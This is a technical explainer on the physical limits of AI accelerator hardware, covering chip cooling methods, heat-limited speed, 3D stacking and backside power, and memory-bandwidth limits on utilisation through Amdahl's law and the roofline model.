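In an air-cooled server, the lid passes heat to a block of metal fins and fans blow air between them. Air holds little heat for its volume. Carrying away 700 watts with air that warms by 20 °C takes about 29 litres a second, whereas water would need less than a hundredth of a litre. Fins partly compensate with their large surface, but this requires a heat sink much bigger than the chip. Tuckerman and Pease noted that air could cool a single 100-watt chip, but that a high-performance heat exchanger would be at least 10 centimetres across, too large for chips that have to sit close together.

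Other researchers had suggested in the 1970s that heat removal would limit such closely packed chips to about 20 watts per square centimetre. Air-cooled H100 servers remove four times as much heat per square centimetre of die, partly because each chip has a heat sink many times its area. Most data centres still use air cooling, according to Tom's Hardware, but operators have been moving to liquid since the H100 generation.

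### Cold plates

Cold plates are the usual form of liquid cooling for AI chips. Water flows through narrow passages in the plate without boiling. Semiconductor Engineering's *Liquid Cooling Gains Traction In Data Centers* describes this method, called single-phase cooling, as predominant.

A TSMC test gives a good idea of how much heat cold plates can remove. Its engineers built a package the size of a large GPU, with heaters in place of working circuits, and cooled it with water at 40 °C. A conventional cold plate removed 1.9 to 2.3 kilowatts from a lidded package at 1 to 2 litres a minute, and 2.5 to 3.0 kilowatts without the lid. The heaters covered about 14 square centimetres, so this is about 130–160 watts per square centimetre with the lid and 180–210 without it. Rubin's 144 watts per square centimetre is already within the range for lidded packages.

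Better materials could raise these figures. HP (2025) is developing a silicon cold plate, which expands at nearly the same rate as the die when heated and so puts less strain on the joint between them. IBM researchers bonded a similar cooler to a chip with solder or silver-filled epoxy and removed over 500 watts per square centimetre in the laboratory, according to Electronics Cooling's *A practical implementation of silicon microchannel coolers* (2007). The bond still resists heat flow, but much less than ordinary paste does.

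### Immersion and boiling

Operators can also submerge whole servers in a liquid that doesn't conduct electricity. In the two-phase version, the liquid boils on the hot parts, and the vapour condenses on a cold surface above and drips back. Boiling absorbs a lot of heat without raising the liquid's temperature, so all the chips stay at nearly the same temperature.

Above a certain heat flux, though, bubbles form faster than they can escape and merge into a film of vapour. The film insulates the chip, which then heats up rapidly. With the fluids commonly used for electronics, this happens at roughly 15 to 20 W/cm² on a smooth surface. Tiny fins and pits raise the limit, and a finned surface had passed 100 W/cm² in the laboratory by 1984. That is still less than TSMC measured for cold plates, so the main attraction of immersion is that it cools everything in the server at once.

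Boiling the liquid inside a cold plate works better, because the flow sweeps the bubbles away. The University of Maryland's *The neverending thirst of air cooling* describes one such design, covered with microscopic pillars, that boils all of the liquid passing through it. Many of the usual fluids are PFAS, the long-lasting pollutants known as "forever chemicals", which is a serious drawback because a data centre would need tonnes of fluid. Tom's Hardware reports limited adoption of immersion so far but says it may become unavoidable within three or four years. That is doubtful, given the results for cold plates and etched channels.

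### Channels etched into the silicon

Engineers can remove the interface material altogether by running water through the die itself. The water has to flow in very narrow channels, for a reason that Tuckerman and Pease worked out in 1981. The heat that passes from a wall to the water, per unit of area and per degree, is

*h* = *k* × Nu / *D*

where *k* is the water's conductivity, Nu is a number between 3 and 9 that depends on the channel's shape, and *D* is about twice the width of a deep, narrow channel. Heat has to diffuse from the wall to the middle of the flow, so halving the width doubles *h*. Narrow channels also need more pressure, and this sets the best width.

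For a chip one centimetre square and a pressure of two atmospheres, their best design had channels 57 micrometres wide, about the width of a human hair. This gives an *h* of 3.2 watts per square centimetre per degree. The channel walls have 6.4 times the area of the chip and work at about three quarters of full effectiveness, so they transfer 15 watts per degree, which is equivalent to 0.065 °C per watt. The warming of the water adds 0.022, for a predicted total of 0.087. In their experiment, they measured 0.090 °C per watt and removed 790 watts per square centimetre at a temperature rise of 71 °C.

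The result has held up well, but it was measured on one square centimetre of silicon, heated evenly by a thin film. Larger dies are harder to cool because the water has to travel farther. By the paper's formulas, the thermal resistance of each square centimetre grows with the square root of the channel's length, if the pressure stays the same and the designer chooses the best channel width for the new length. On a die the size of the H100's, the water would then remove about 400 watts per square centimetre with a 60 °C temperature rise.

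van Erp, Soleiman Zadeh Ardebili and Nela (2020), in *Co-designing electronics with microfluidics for more sustainable cooling*, with other colleagues, avoided long channels by adding a manifold, a second set of passages that delivers and collects water at many points along the chip. They reported removing over 1,700 watts from each square centimetre, using only 0.57 watts of pumping power per square centimetre. In their supplementary data, the best result is 1,690 watts per square centimetre at a 60 °C rise, compared with 667 for the 1981 design on the same basis. The heated area was only 0.081 square centimetres, however, and the total power was 137 watts. A die as large as the H100's would need a hundred times the flow, about 6 litres a minute, spread evenly over the whole surface. That isn't an unreasonable amount of water, but the experiment provides no evidence that a manifold could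 distribute it so well.

Microsoft's tests are closer to an actual product. In 2025 the company announced that etched channels had removed heat up to three times better than cold plates and cut the silicon's maximum temperature rise by 65% (Bolgar, *AI chips are getting hotter*). The two claims are nearly equivalent, since a chip with 35% of the temperature rise could take 2.9 times the power before getting as hot as it did originally. In *Liquid cooling for CPUs*, heise online complained that Microsoft gave only relative improvements. Microsoft's *Microfluidic cooling* (2025) mentions more than 1,000 watts per square centimetre, but cites other researchers' papers for that figure.

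Microsoft presented more detailed results in 2026. According to Ahmad and colleagues, its engineers etched straight channels into a working NVIDIA GH200, which has a GPU of the H100's generation, and ran real programs on it. The GPU's thermal resistance fell by 51 to 60%, so it could run at 2.0 to 2.5 times the power at the same temperature. This is probably the best evidence for AI hardware, because the chip had its real hot spots. The thermal resistance of the memory stacks fell by only 27 to 37% because they still had a cold plate. Memory could therefore overheat first.

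TSMC tested a different structure, in which water flows between microscopic silicon pillars on the back of the dies. At 8 litres a minute, it removed 5.3 kilowatts, or about 370 watts per square centimetre. At 2 litres a minute, it did no better than a cold plate on a lidless package, so its advantage depends on a high flow rate.

| Test | Heated area (cm²) | Heat flux (W/cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| TSMC, cold plate with lid | 14 | 130–160 |
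| TSMC, cold plate without lid | 14 | 180–210 |
| TSMC, silicon pillars | 14 | 370 |
| Tuckerman and Pease, adjusted to a 60 °C rise | 1 | 667 |
| van Erp and colleagues, 60 °C rise | 0.081 | 1,690 |

The highest figures come from the smallest areas, and for AI chips the TSMC rows are the ones to plan with.

Etched channels are difficult to manufacture and maintain, but no physical law keeps them out of commercial AI chips. Bolgar reports that the channels must be deep enough not to clog and shallow enough not to weaken the silicon, and that the package must never leak. Over six months, Microsoft recorded 9 possible clogging events in about 4,370 observations and no measurable erosion. It has run a single GH200 node for several weeks and is still testing how often a whole cluster would fail. Sashi Majety, a Microsoft programme manager, said a company relying on cold plates could be "stuck"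 in as little as five years. Microsoft has an interest in promoting its alternative, but Rubin's heat flux makes the estimate believable.

### The speed limit that heat sets

With a given cooling system, the fastest a die can run is

FLOP/s per die = heat flux × area × FLOP per joule

Lithography limits a die's area to about 8 square centimetres, so its maximum speed depends on heat flux and energy efficiency. The next table gives that maximum for one such die in 4-bit arithmetic, with a column for each of three efficiencies: Rubin's 15 × 10^12 FLOP per joule; twice that, which is about what industry roadmaps project for logic over the next dozen years; and 4,700 × 10^12, the central estimate of the ceiling for conventional chips.

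| Heat flux | Rubin's efficiency | Twice Rubin's | Conventional ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 144 W/cm² (Rubin) | 1.8 × 10^16 | 3.5 × 10^16 | 5.4 × 10^18 |
| 370 W/cm² (TSMC's pillars) | 4.5 × 10^16 | 9.0 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| 1,690 W/cm² (van Erp and colleagues) | 2.1 × 10^17 | 4.1 × 10^17 | 6.4 × 10^19 |

Better cooling alone would allow a 2.6-fold increase in speed with the best method shown at full size, or 12-fold if the small-area result carried over to whole dies. Better efficiency alone would allow a 2-fold increase according to the roadmaps, and about 310-fold at the ceiling. Combined, these gains would multiply to about 5-fold in the near term and 3,600-fold at the extreme. Cooling and efficiency therefore matter about equally in the near term, but efficiency could increase speed far more in the long run.

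A die at the bottom row's 1,690 watts per square centimetre would draw 13.5 kilowatts. At 0.7 volts, that is a current of 19,000 amperes, compared with about 1,600 for each of Rubin's dies. The metal that delivers the current would also produce a lot of heat.

Raising the heat limit doesn't make a chip faster unless it has enough transistors to use the extra power. On imec's roadmap, logic density rises by a factor of 3.2 between N2 and 2038. If energy per operation halves over the same period and the clock rate stays the same, heat flux will rise by a factor of about 1.6. That would take it from Rubin's 144 watts per square centimetre to 230, slightly more than cold plates removed without a lid and well below the 370 of TSMC's pillars. Known methods therefore look able to cool a single layer of transistors through the 2030s, but stacked layers produce more heat under the same surface.

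### Are today's GPUs limited by heat?

People who forecast AI hardware disagree about whether heat limits GPU performance. Some argue that power, not the number of transistors, has limited GPUs for years, and that extra transistors would mostly add to the dark silicon that has to sit idle. Others reply that GPUs already run at a point where extra power adds very little speed. They argue that if heat were the constraint, designers could lower the clock rate slightly, save a lot of power, and use it to run more transistors.

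The second group is right about how power and speed are related. Power is proportional to the clock rate times the square of the voltage, and near a chip's top speed the voltage has to rise roughly in step with the clock rate. Power therefore grows roughly with the cube of the clock rate, so doubling the power makes the chip only about 26% faster. Silicon Semiconductor's *Imec mitigates thermal bottleneck in 3D HBM on GPU architectures* describes a simulation of memory stacked on a GPU that is consistent with this. Halving the GPU's clock rate lowered the peak temperature from 120 °C to below 100 °C and slowed AI training by only 28%. But the slowdown may have been small partly because some of the work was waiting for memory anyway, so the simulation doesn't isolate the effect of power.

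NVIDIA's choices also suggest that heat is not yet a hard limit. Tom's Hardware reported that the company raised Rubin's power by 500 watts to increase its clock rate and memory bandwidth. Even if all of that power had gone into the clock, the cube rule implies that the clock rate would have risen by only about 8%. A company struggling to remove heat would be unlikely to accept 28% more heat for such a small gain. The increase makes sense commercially because the chip costs its buyer far more than the electricity does.

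The first group's argument will get stronger as voltages fall. Going from 0.7 volts to the practical minimum of about 0.5 would halve the energy per operation, so a chip could have twice as many active transistors at a given clock rate without producing more heat. Once the voltage reaches that minimum, slowing the clock reduces power only in proportion. Doubling the active transistors would then require halving the clock rate to stay within the same heat limit, so the chip would do no more work than before.

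## Stacking chips in layers when transistors stop shrinking

If transistors stop shrinking, manufacturers can still fit more of them over each square millimetre by stacking circuits in layers. Two layers hold twice as many transistors as one. Stacking also shortens the wires, which saves energy. A die of 800 square millimetres is about 28 millimetres across, while the same circuits on four layers would fit in a square 14 millimetres across. Memory could gain the most, because fetching data from a separate chip uses a lot of energy, and a memory die on top of the processor can be less than a tenth of a millimetre away.

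A manufacturer can build one transistor on top of another, bond two finished logic dies together, or place memory on a processor. Bonding two logic dies doubles the arithmetic units but also the heat. Memory produces much less heat than logic, but it makes it harder for the processor's heat to escape. Stacking transistors makes a single die somewhat denser.

### Stacked transistor pairs

Stacking n-type and p-type transistors in pairs makes standard cells shorter. Engineers measure a cell's height in tracks, the number of fine wires that fit across it. imec's *Logic CMOS scaling* gives 6 tracks for fins, 5 for nanosheets and 4 for stacked pairs. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* projects that stacked pairs will eventually reach 3. Going from 5 tracks to 3 would make logic 1.7 times as dense at the same gate pitch and track width. SemiAnalysis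 puts the gain at about 1.5 times, and manufacturers can make the switch to stacked pairs only once.

*Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes several working devices. Samsung built stacked pairs of transistors at a gate pitch of 42 nm, which imec expects for its mid-2030s nodes. Intel's stacked inverters worked at a pitch of 45 nm and at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt. A pitch that small no longer looks like the main obstacle, but making a few good devices is much easier than making a chip with billions of them.

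Denser logic also runs hotter. TechSpot reports simulations by James Myers and colleagues at imec in which power density rose by 12 to 15% from the A10 node, expected around 2030, to the A5 node, expected around 2035. At the same voltage, this made chips about 9 °C hotter. On imec's roadmap, logic density increases by a factor of about 1.5 between those nodes, so the researchers seem to assume that power per transistor falls by about a quarter, and a smaller drop would make the chips hotter.

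### The thermal cost of a second logic die

If a manufacturer stacks two dies that each give off as much heat as NVIDIA's H100, or 86 watts per square centimetre, all 172 watts per square centimetre have to leave through the top. The temperature rise along the path from the silicon to the water would double, from about 41 °C with one die to about 82 °C with two.

Heat from the lower die also has to cross the bond between the dies. Chen, Lofrano and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond HBM-on-GPU*, an imec study, model such a bond as 13 micrometres thick with a thermal conductivity of 3.6 watts per metre per degree, about 40 times lower than silicon's. With heat flux in watts per square metre, this gives

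rise across the bond = 860,000 × 0.000013 / 3.6 ≈ 3.1 °C

The lower die would therefore be about 85 °C hotter than the coolant, reaching about 125 °C with water at 40 °C. The upper die's wiring, which is largely insulator, would raise this temperature further. Nearly all of the increase comes from pushing twice the heat through the same lid and cold plate, so improving the cooler would help much more than improving the bond between the dies.

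This changes in taller stacks. The top bond carries the heat of every die below it, the next bond carries the heat of one die fewer, and so on. For *n* identical dies, the bonds together add

3.1 °C × *n*(*n* − 1) / 2

That is 140 °C for ten dies, before counting the lid and cold plate.

Designers could avoid the extra heat by running each die more slowly. Since power grows roughly with the cube of the clock rate, two dies at half power would each run at 79% of full speed and together do about 1.6 times the work of one die at full power. With almost three dies, the voltage reaches its practical minimum and the gain stops at about 2 times.

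### Power from the back of the chip

Most chips receive power and signals from the same side. The Economist's *How to build more powerful chips without frying the data centre* (2025) describes 10 to 20 layers of metal wiring above the transistors, with thick power lines at the top. The connections from these lines to the transistors can take up nearly a fifth of the area available for signal wires. Backside power delivery moves the power lines to the other side of the transistors, which leaves more room for signals and allows thicker power lines with less resistance.

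Moving the power wiring to the back of the chip raised the clock rate by over 6% and cut power loss by 30% in Intel's tests, Slashdot reported in 2023. Intel already uses this method in its Panther Lake processors, according to Wccftech. TSMC's A16 process combines it with improved transistors. The VLSI Symposium highlights say A16 is 8 to 10% faster than TSMC's N2P process at the same power, or uses 15 to 20% less power at the same speed.

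A manufacturer reaches the transistors from behind by bonding the finished wafer face down to a second wafer and removing almost all of the original silicon. In an ordinary die, that silicon is hundreds of micrometres thick and carries heat sideways, away from hot spots. Without it, heat must cross the signal wiring and the bond before it reaches thick silicon again. Semiconductor Engineering's *Powering CFETs from the backside* notes that the thick power lines also conduct some heat. Hot spots can still appear in a chip whose cooling is adequate overall.

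imec's estimate that backside power could make a chip about 14 °C hotter comes from Vermeersch, Mishra and colleagues (2024), in *Multiscale Thermal Impact of BSPDN*. They simulated an 80-core server chip at a resolution of one micrometre, using maps of where real workloads consume power. They attributed the extra 14 °C to the thermal resistance of the wiring and the bond, combined with the way backside power changes how heat spreads. Uneven power use made the hot spots much worse, so a simulation that spread the same power evenly would have underestimated the problem.

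The energy savings could offset much of this. If a chip runs 60 °C above its coolant, using 15 to 20% less power would make it 9 to 12 °C cooler. If the designer uses the improvement for speed instead, the chip will run the full 14 °C hotter.

Better control of hot spots can also help. Intel put temperature sensors less than 216 micrometres apart in a stacked AI processor, so that the processor could slow down individual cores when they overheated. According to the VLSI Symposium highlights, this cut the delay on a neural-network workload by 24%.

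### Memory above or below the logic

Backside power and stacked memory can worsen each other's heat problems. In *Thermal Insights of 3-D BS-PDN in Cloud Server SoC Using TCAD Modeling*, Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2026) simulated both in a server chip at imec's A10 node. With 80 cores, the chip with backside power and memory on top of the logic was about 20 °C hotter than a flat design with power from the front, a 46% larger temperature rise.

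The order of the dies matters because the cooler sits on top. If the logic is on top, its heat no longer has to pass through the memory. In the 80-core chip with an uneven power map, this arrangement limited the penalty to about 15 °C, or 22% of a baseline of about 68 °C. The 20 °C penalty with the memory on top was relative to a baseline of about 45 °C, so the benefit is larger than the 5 °C difference suggests. In a 320-core chip with advanced cooling, putting the logic on top instead of the memory lowered the temperature by about 29 °C.

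The disadvantage is that power and outside signals then have to reach the logic through the memory die. An AI chip draws so much current that it would need a great many of these connections, and they take up space that could hold memory cells.

### High-bandwidth memory on a GPU

AI chips already use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of several DRAM dies. The stacks sit beside the GPU and take up much of its edge. Moving them on top of the GPU would shorten the connections and free the edges for links to other GPUs. But DRAM stores each bit as charge in a tiny capacitor, and it loses that charge faster when it is hot, so the memory may overheat before the processor does.

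imec's 2025 simulation of this design, reported by Silicon Semiconductor, placed four HBM stacks of twelve dies each on one GPU, with the cooling on top of the memory. The GPU reached 141.7 °C, compared with 69.1 °C when the stacks stood beside it under the same cooling. With a combination of changes, imec brought the peak down to 70.8 °C. The measures it studied included merging the memory stacks, improving the silicon that carries heat past them, cooling the package from both sides and slowing the GPU.

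Halving the clock rate accounted for about 20 °C of the reduction but made training steps 28% slower. Cooling from both sides probably accounts for much of the rest. imec argues that the slower design still does more computing per unit of area, because four GPUs fit in a package that would otherwise hold one or two. Four slowed GPUs do the work of about three at full speed, so the package would be roughly 1.5 times as fast as one with two full-speed GPUs, though the buyer would have to pay for four.

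The temperatures in such simulations depend heavily on the assumed power and cooling. *Thermal Analysis of 3D GPU-Memory Architectures with Boron Nitride Interposer* (2025) reports a hot spot of 315 °C in a GPU with 20 HBM modules in one layer, far above what a working chip could survive. Spreading the modules over 20 layers lowered the peak temperature by only a little over 10 °C. Comparing designs within one model is more informative than comparing temperatures from different models.

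Another way to remove the heat is to stand the memory dies on edge. In a flat stack, heat from the GPU has to cross every memory die and every bond between them, which *A Review of Multiscale Thermal Modeling in Heterogeneous 3D ICs* (2026) identifies as key bottlenecks. Chen and colleagues stood the dies upright with plates of silicon, copper or diamond between them, so that heat could flow up along the plates. The table gives some of their results.

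| Memory on the GPU | Capacity (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Peak temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat HBM stacks | 202 | – | 121.7 |
| On edge, 3 mm tall, silicon plates | 202 | 58.8 | 103.4 |
| On edge, 5 mm tall, copper plates | 337 | 58.8 | 100.2 |
| Same, two dies per plate | 506 | 88.2 | 112.7 |
| Same, two thinner dies per plate | 674 | 117.6 | 118.7 |
| On edge, 5 mm tall, diamond plates | 337 | 58.8 | 86.9 |

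Of the designs in the table, only the one with diamond plates stays below 100 °C, a key target for memory in imec's 2025 study. The peak temperature listed for that design assumes large memory dies. Smaller dies are easier to make, but they need filler between them that conducts heat poorly, which raises the peak to 91.5 °C.

Chen and colleagues also simulated training Qwen 3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, on 8, 16 and 32 GPUs. Standing the memory on edge made the training steps faster than flat HBM did, but the larger stacks were hardly faster than the 3-millimetre one. With the 3-millimetre stack, the GPUs were already spending most of their time on arithmetic, so more memory bandwidth helped little.

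Some of the necessary manufacturing already works. The VLSI Symposium highlights describe a test device with eight DRAM dies stacked on a logic die, each with only about 3 micrometres of silicon. Its bandwidth is about 0.25 terabits per second per square millimetre. Over an area the size of the H100's die, that would be 25 terabytes per second, about seven times the H100's memory bandwidth, but the test device had only about one gigabyte of memory.

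### Veedrac's case for a 20- to 100-fold gain

Epoch AI cites a 2021 estimate of a 20- to 100-fold gain in transistor density, made by a writer who uses the name Veedrac. Veedrac argued that engineers are still far from the physical limits on packing circuits together, and that stacking circuits in many layers could keep density growing once transistors stop shrinking.

The two ends of the range appear to measure different things. The factor of 20 is the projected increase in transistors per square millimetre. NVIDIA's 2020 GPUs had roughly 50 million, and Veedrac took the industry's roadmap to imply about 1,000 million by 2028.

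The factor of 100 seems to concern volume. Veedrac imagined a block 30 millimetres square and 4 millimetres tall, with 100 layers of logic and 100 trillion transistors. Each layer would be 40 micrometres thick, and each transistor would cover a square about 32 nanometres on a side. If a transistor needed only a cube of that size, and wires and power supply increased the volume tenfold, a layer could be about 0.3 micrometres thick. The same block would then hold about 100 times as many transistors.

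The area estimate looks attainable, but late. NVIDIA's Rubin has about 210 million transistors per square millimetre, 4 times as many as the GPUs of 2020. Imec's roadmap to 2038 would add another factor of 3.2, bringing the gain to about 13 times, and a second logic layer would bring it to about 27 times. This projection is rough because memory circuits shrink more slowly than logic and the roadmap starts from a slightly newer process than Rubin's.

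A tenfold allowance for wiring and power looks too small. Chips have 10 to 20 layers of wiring. Even at 40 nm each, 15 layers would take up 0.6 micrometres, and the power lines are much thicker. Still, the 3-micrometre memory dies show that stacked layers can be far thinner than 40 micrometres.

Veedrac also cited flash memory, which already had 144 layers, as evidence that 100 layers of logic were plausible. Flash layer counts have kept growing, and the VLSI Symposium highlights describe two bonded arrays with 218 layers each. But manufacturers deposit many flash layers first and then etch the memory cells through all of them together. Logic needs a separate printed pattern on every layer, and far more of the circuitry is active at once.

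Heat is the most serious objection. If each transistor used as much power as one in Rubin, Veedrac's block of 100 trillion transistors would draw about 680 kilowatts, or 76 kilowatts per square centimetre of its base. That is about 200 times what TSMC's silicon pillars removed from a full-size package. At 0.7 volts, the block would also need nearly a million amperes.

Veedrac proposed running coolant through the stack. This would help, but each layer would still give off about 760 watts per square centimetre, close to what Tuckerman and Pease removed from a single small piece of silicon in 1981. Their best design called for channels about 365 micrometres deep. Adding channels that deep to every layer would make the block ten times as tall and lose most of the density. Stacking so many layers of logic would make sense only if the transistors used much less power.

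Veedrac later acknowledged that the argument should have covered energy efficiency, and suggested slower clocks and more memory per unit of computing. Slower clocks give at most about a twofold gain at today's practical minimum voltage. Adding memory is more promising because only a small part of it is active at any moment. However, imec's simulations suggest that memory still needs good paths for heat to escape.

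Stacking logic also does little to make arithmetic cheaper. Each bonded layer comes from a fully processed wafer, and a bad bond can ruin the layers already in place. If each bond had a 99% chance of success, only 37% of 100-layer stacks would work. Two dies side by side do as much arithmetic as two in a stack and have twice the surface for cooling, so a second logic layer is worth its cost only if the shorter connections make up for the harder cooling.

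## Keeping all the cores on one chip busy

Extra arithmetic units make a chip faster only while they have work to do. They sit idle when a program reaches a step that can't be divided among them or when memory can't deliver numbers fast enough.

### Amdahl's law and Gustafson's reply

Amdahl (1967), an engineer at IBM, estimated that about 40% of the instructions computers executed were housekeeping, such as managing data, which had to run one after another. Programmers might halve that share but were very unlikely to cut it to a third, so he concluded that extra processors could speed up a program at most five to seven times. His paper has no equations, but engineers now write the argument as Amdahl's law:

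speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*) / *N*)

Here *N* is the number of cores and *s* is the serial share, the part of the running time on a single core that goes to work no other core can help with. For a serial share of 0.1% and the 16,896 ordinary cores of an H100, the speed-up is

1 / (0.001 + 0.999 / 16,896) ≈ 940

Nearly 17,000 cores would do the work of 940, and an unlimited number would do the work of only 1,000.

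Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, replied that people who get a larger machine usually give it a larger problem. The parallel part of the work grows with the problem, while the serial part stays about the same. If *s*′ is the serial share of the running time on the parallel machine, then

scaled speed-up = *N* − (*N* − 1) × *s*′

With *s*′ at 0.1%, the H100's cores would give a speed-up of about 16,880. Gustafson reported speed-ups of 1,016 to 1,021 on a machine with 1,024 processors, for three physics simulations with serial shares of 0.4 to 0.8%. He contrasted these with Amdahl's law, which allows a speed-up of only 110 to 200 at such shares. The contrast is somewhat unfair, because his percentages reproduce his speed-ups only if they are shares of the time on the parallel machine. On a single processor, the serial share of the same enlarged problems would have been below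 0.001%. The two formulas agree when the serial share is measured the same way in both. Gustafson was still right that, in practice, a larger problem makes the serial share smaller.

Matrix multiplication suits his argument well. Doubling the width of two square matrices multiplies the arithmetic by eight but hardly changes the time needed to start the operation. Even the product of two 130 × 130 matrices contains 16,900 independent sums, enough to give one to each ordinary core on an H100.

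Amdahl's law still limits the gain from faster tensor cores, because they speed up only part of the work. NVIDIA notes that as tensor cores get faster, the exponential functions in a language model's attention layers (which relate each token to the others) can become a bottleneck. Its Rubin GPU therefore computes 16-bit exponentials four times as fast per multiprocessor as the first Blackwell chips did. Rubin can also start an operation as soon as part of its input is ready, which shortens the idle time between operations.

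### The roofline model

To multiply two *d* × *d* matrices, a chip does about 2*d*³ operations but moves only about 3*d*² numbers, because it reads two matrices and writes one. That is 2*d*/3 operations per number, or *d*/3 per byte if the numbers are 16-bit (two bytes each). Because this ratio grows with *d*, the matrices must be large to keep the cores busy while the next numbers arrive.

Williams, Waterman and Patterson (2008), in *Roofline*, turned this into a simple upper limit on speed:

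attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of peak FLOP/s and (bandwidth × operations per byte)

On a graph, the limit rises with the number of operations per byte until it reaches the chip's peak speed, then stays flat, like the outline of a roof. The corner, or ridge point, is where the number of operations per byte equals peak speed divided by bandwidth. Work with fewer operations per byte has to wait for memory.

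NVIDIA lists Rubin's peak as 4 × 10^15 FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers and its memory bandwidth as 19.2 terabytes per second. The ridge point is therefore about 208 operations per byte, and the smallest efficient matrix follows from

*d* / 3 = 208, so *d* ≈ 625

With 4-bit numbers, the peak is 35 × 10^15 FLOP/s and each number takes half a byte, which gives a *d* of about 1,400. If the chip reads 4-bit numbers but writes its results in 16 bits, *d* has to be about 2,700. These are minimums, since the formula assumes each number crosses between the memory and the chip only once and the memory always runs at full speed.

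### Peak speed has outgrown memory

When AMD went from two to four cores in its Opteron processors in the 2000s, peak speed rose more than fourfold but memory bandwidth stayed the same. According to Williams and colleagues, this raised the ridge point, the minimum number of operations a program must do per byte of memory traffic to reach peak speed, from 1.0 to 4.4. Ridge points have since risen much further in GPUs.

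Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the memory capacity of NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs doubled every 3.3 years from 2007 to 2025 and their memory bandwidth every 3.4 years, while their 16-bit computing speed doubled every 1.43 years. The number of operations a chip could do per byte of bandwidth therefore rose by about 32% a year. In Epoch AI's 2023 data, speed and memory both grew more slowly, with bandwidth doubling about every four years.

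| Chip | 16-bit peak (10^12 FLOP/s) | Memory (GB) | Bandwidth (TB/s) | Smallest *d*, 16-bit | Smallest *d*, shortest format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 (2016) | 19 | 16 | 0.73 | 80 | 80 |
| H100 (2022) | 989 | 80 | 3.3 | 900 | 900 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 2,250 | 270 | 7.9 | 850 | 1,300 |
| Rubin (2026) | 4,000 | 288 | 19.2 | 625 | 1,400 |

The bandwidth for Blackwell Ultra comes from NVIDIA's statement that Rubin's "up to 22 TB/s" is 2.8 times as much. For Rubin, the table uses the lower figure of 19.2 TB/s from NVIDIA's specification page.

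From the P100 to Rubin, 16-bit speed grew about 210-fold, memory bandwidth 26-fold and memory capacity 18-fold. The smallest matrix that a chip can multiply efficiently in 16-bit arithmetic also grew, but nearly all of that growth came before 2022, mostly because of tensor cores. Rubin reversed the trend, with 2.4 times the bandwidth of Blackwell Ultra but only 1.8 times the 16-bit speed. Much of the extra bandwidth came from a new generation of memory with an interface twice as wide. Rubin's 4-bit speed rose about as much as its bandwidth, so the smallest efficient matrix barely changed in 4-bit arithmetic. One generation isn't much evidence that bandwidth will keep growing as fast as speed.

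For now, models' full matrices are larger than these minimums. A language model with 8 billion parameters is typically 4,096 numbers wide, and larger models are wider. But when developers split the matrices among many chips, the pieces can fall below the minimums.

### Training compared with generating text

In training, thousands of tokens go through each layer together, so the chip uses each weight thousands of times after reading it once. When a model generates text, each new token depends on the one before, so for a single user only one token goes through at a time. A layer with a *D* × *F* matrix of 16-bit weights does 2*BDF* operations on *B* tokens and reads 2*DF* bytes of weights. If *B* is small, the weights make up almost all the data moved, and the chip does about *B* operations per byte.

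Generating one token at a time therefore means doing one operation per byte read, which limits Rubin to about 0.5% of its 16-bit peak. For a model with 8 billion parameters, Rubin takes 0.8 milliseconds per token to read the 16 gigabytes of weights, while the arithmetic would take about 4 microseconds. Gustafson's reply doesn't help here, because a user who wants one answer quickly has no larger problem to solve.

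Reading the user's prompt is more like training, since the model can process all of the prompt's tokens at once. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that the language model Qwen3 has about 100 times as much memory traffic per operation in generation as in prompt processing. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) found that lowering the clock rate of an H200, a version of the H100 with faster memory, slowed the matrix multiplications in prompt processing, but in generation they were limited by memory at any clock rate.

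A company serving many users can raise *B* by generating tokens for all of them together. Rubin would need about 208 simultaneous conversations to reach its ridge point. But the model also has to store a record of each conversation, called the key-value cache, and read it again for every token. Batching doesn't reduce this traffic, because every conversation has its own cache. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) calculates that the cache for Llama 3 70B takes up 1.3 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes at about 128,000. The model's weights take up 140 of Rubin's 288 gigabytes, which leaves room for about 110 short conversations or 3 long ones.

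Model designers have already made the cache much smaller by letting several parts of the attention layer share one set of entries. GPT-3, an older and larger model that doesn't share entries, has a cache of 19 gigabytes at about 4,000 tokens. Patel and Singh note that the most extreme form of sharing reduces quality somewhat.

### Measured utilisation

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports 21% utilisation for training on NVIDIA's B300 (Blackwell Ultra) while the run was steady, and 18% including the slow periods after restarts. The Llama 3.1 training runs reached 38 to 43% on H100s, according to *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026).

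The newer chips still did more work per second, despite the lower percentage. A B300 running at 21% of its peak does 4.7 × 10^14 FLOP/s, while an H100 at 40% does 4.0 × 10^14. The B300's peak speed is 2.3 times the H100's, but it delivered only about 1.2 times as much. Memory is probably not the only reason, because both figures include time spent waiting for other chips, and Beam uses only some of its weights for each token, which makes the work harder to organise.

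Part of the shortfall can come from the published peak itself. In a test described in *LLMQ* (2025), an L40S multiplied two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices, far above any minimum size, at only three quarters of the advertised speed. One cause can be a power limit that lowers the clock speed. Under a 600-watt limit, the H200 ran its matrix multiplications at 1.5 to 1.6 gigahertz during prompt processing, compared with almost 2 gigahertz for light work.

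The choice of peak also affects the percentage. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) divides the speed of 4-bit training by the chip's 16-bit peak, so its utilisation can exceed 100%. The "GPU utilisation" that monitoring software displays is a different measure, which can stay high while the cores are mostly waiting for memory, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out.

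*Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited* (2026) timed text generation by models with 7 to 8 billion parameters serving one user. On an A100, NVIDIA's data-centre GPU of 2020, Llama 3.1 8B took 19 milliseconds per token with 2,048 tokens of context. Reading the weights and cache at full bandwidth would have taken 8 milliseconds, so the chip ran at 42% of its memory limit and used only about 0.3% of its peak FLOP/s. With 16,384 tokens of context, it ran at 22% of the memory limit. Faster memory alone would not close that gap, because part of the time goes to starting each operation.

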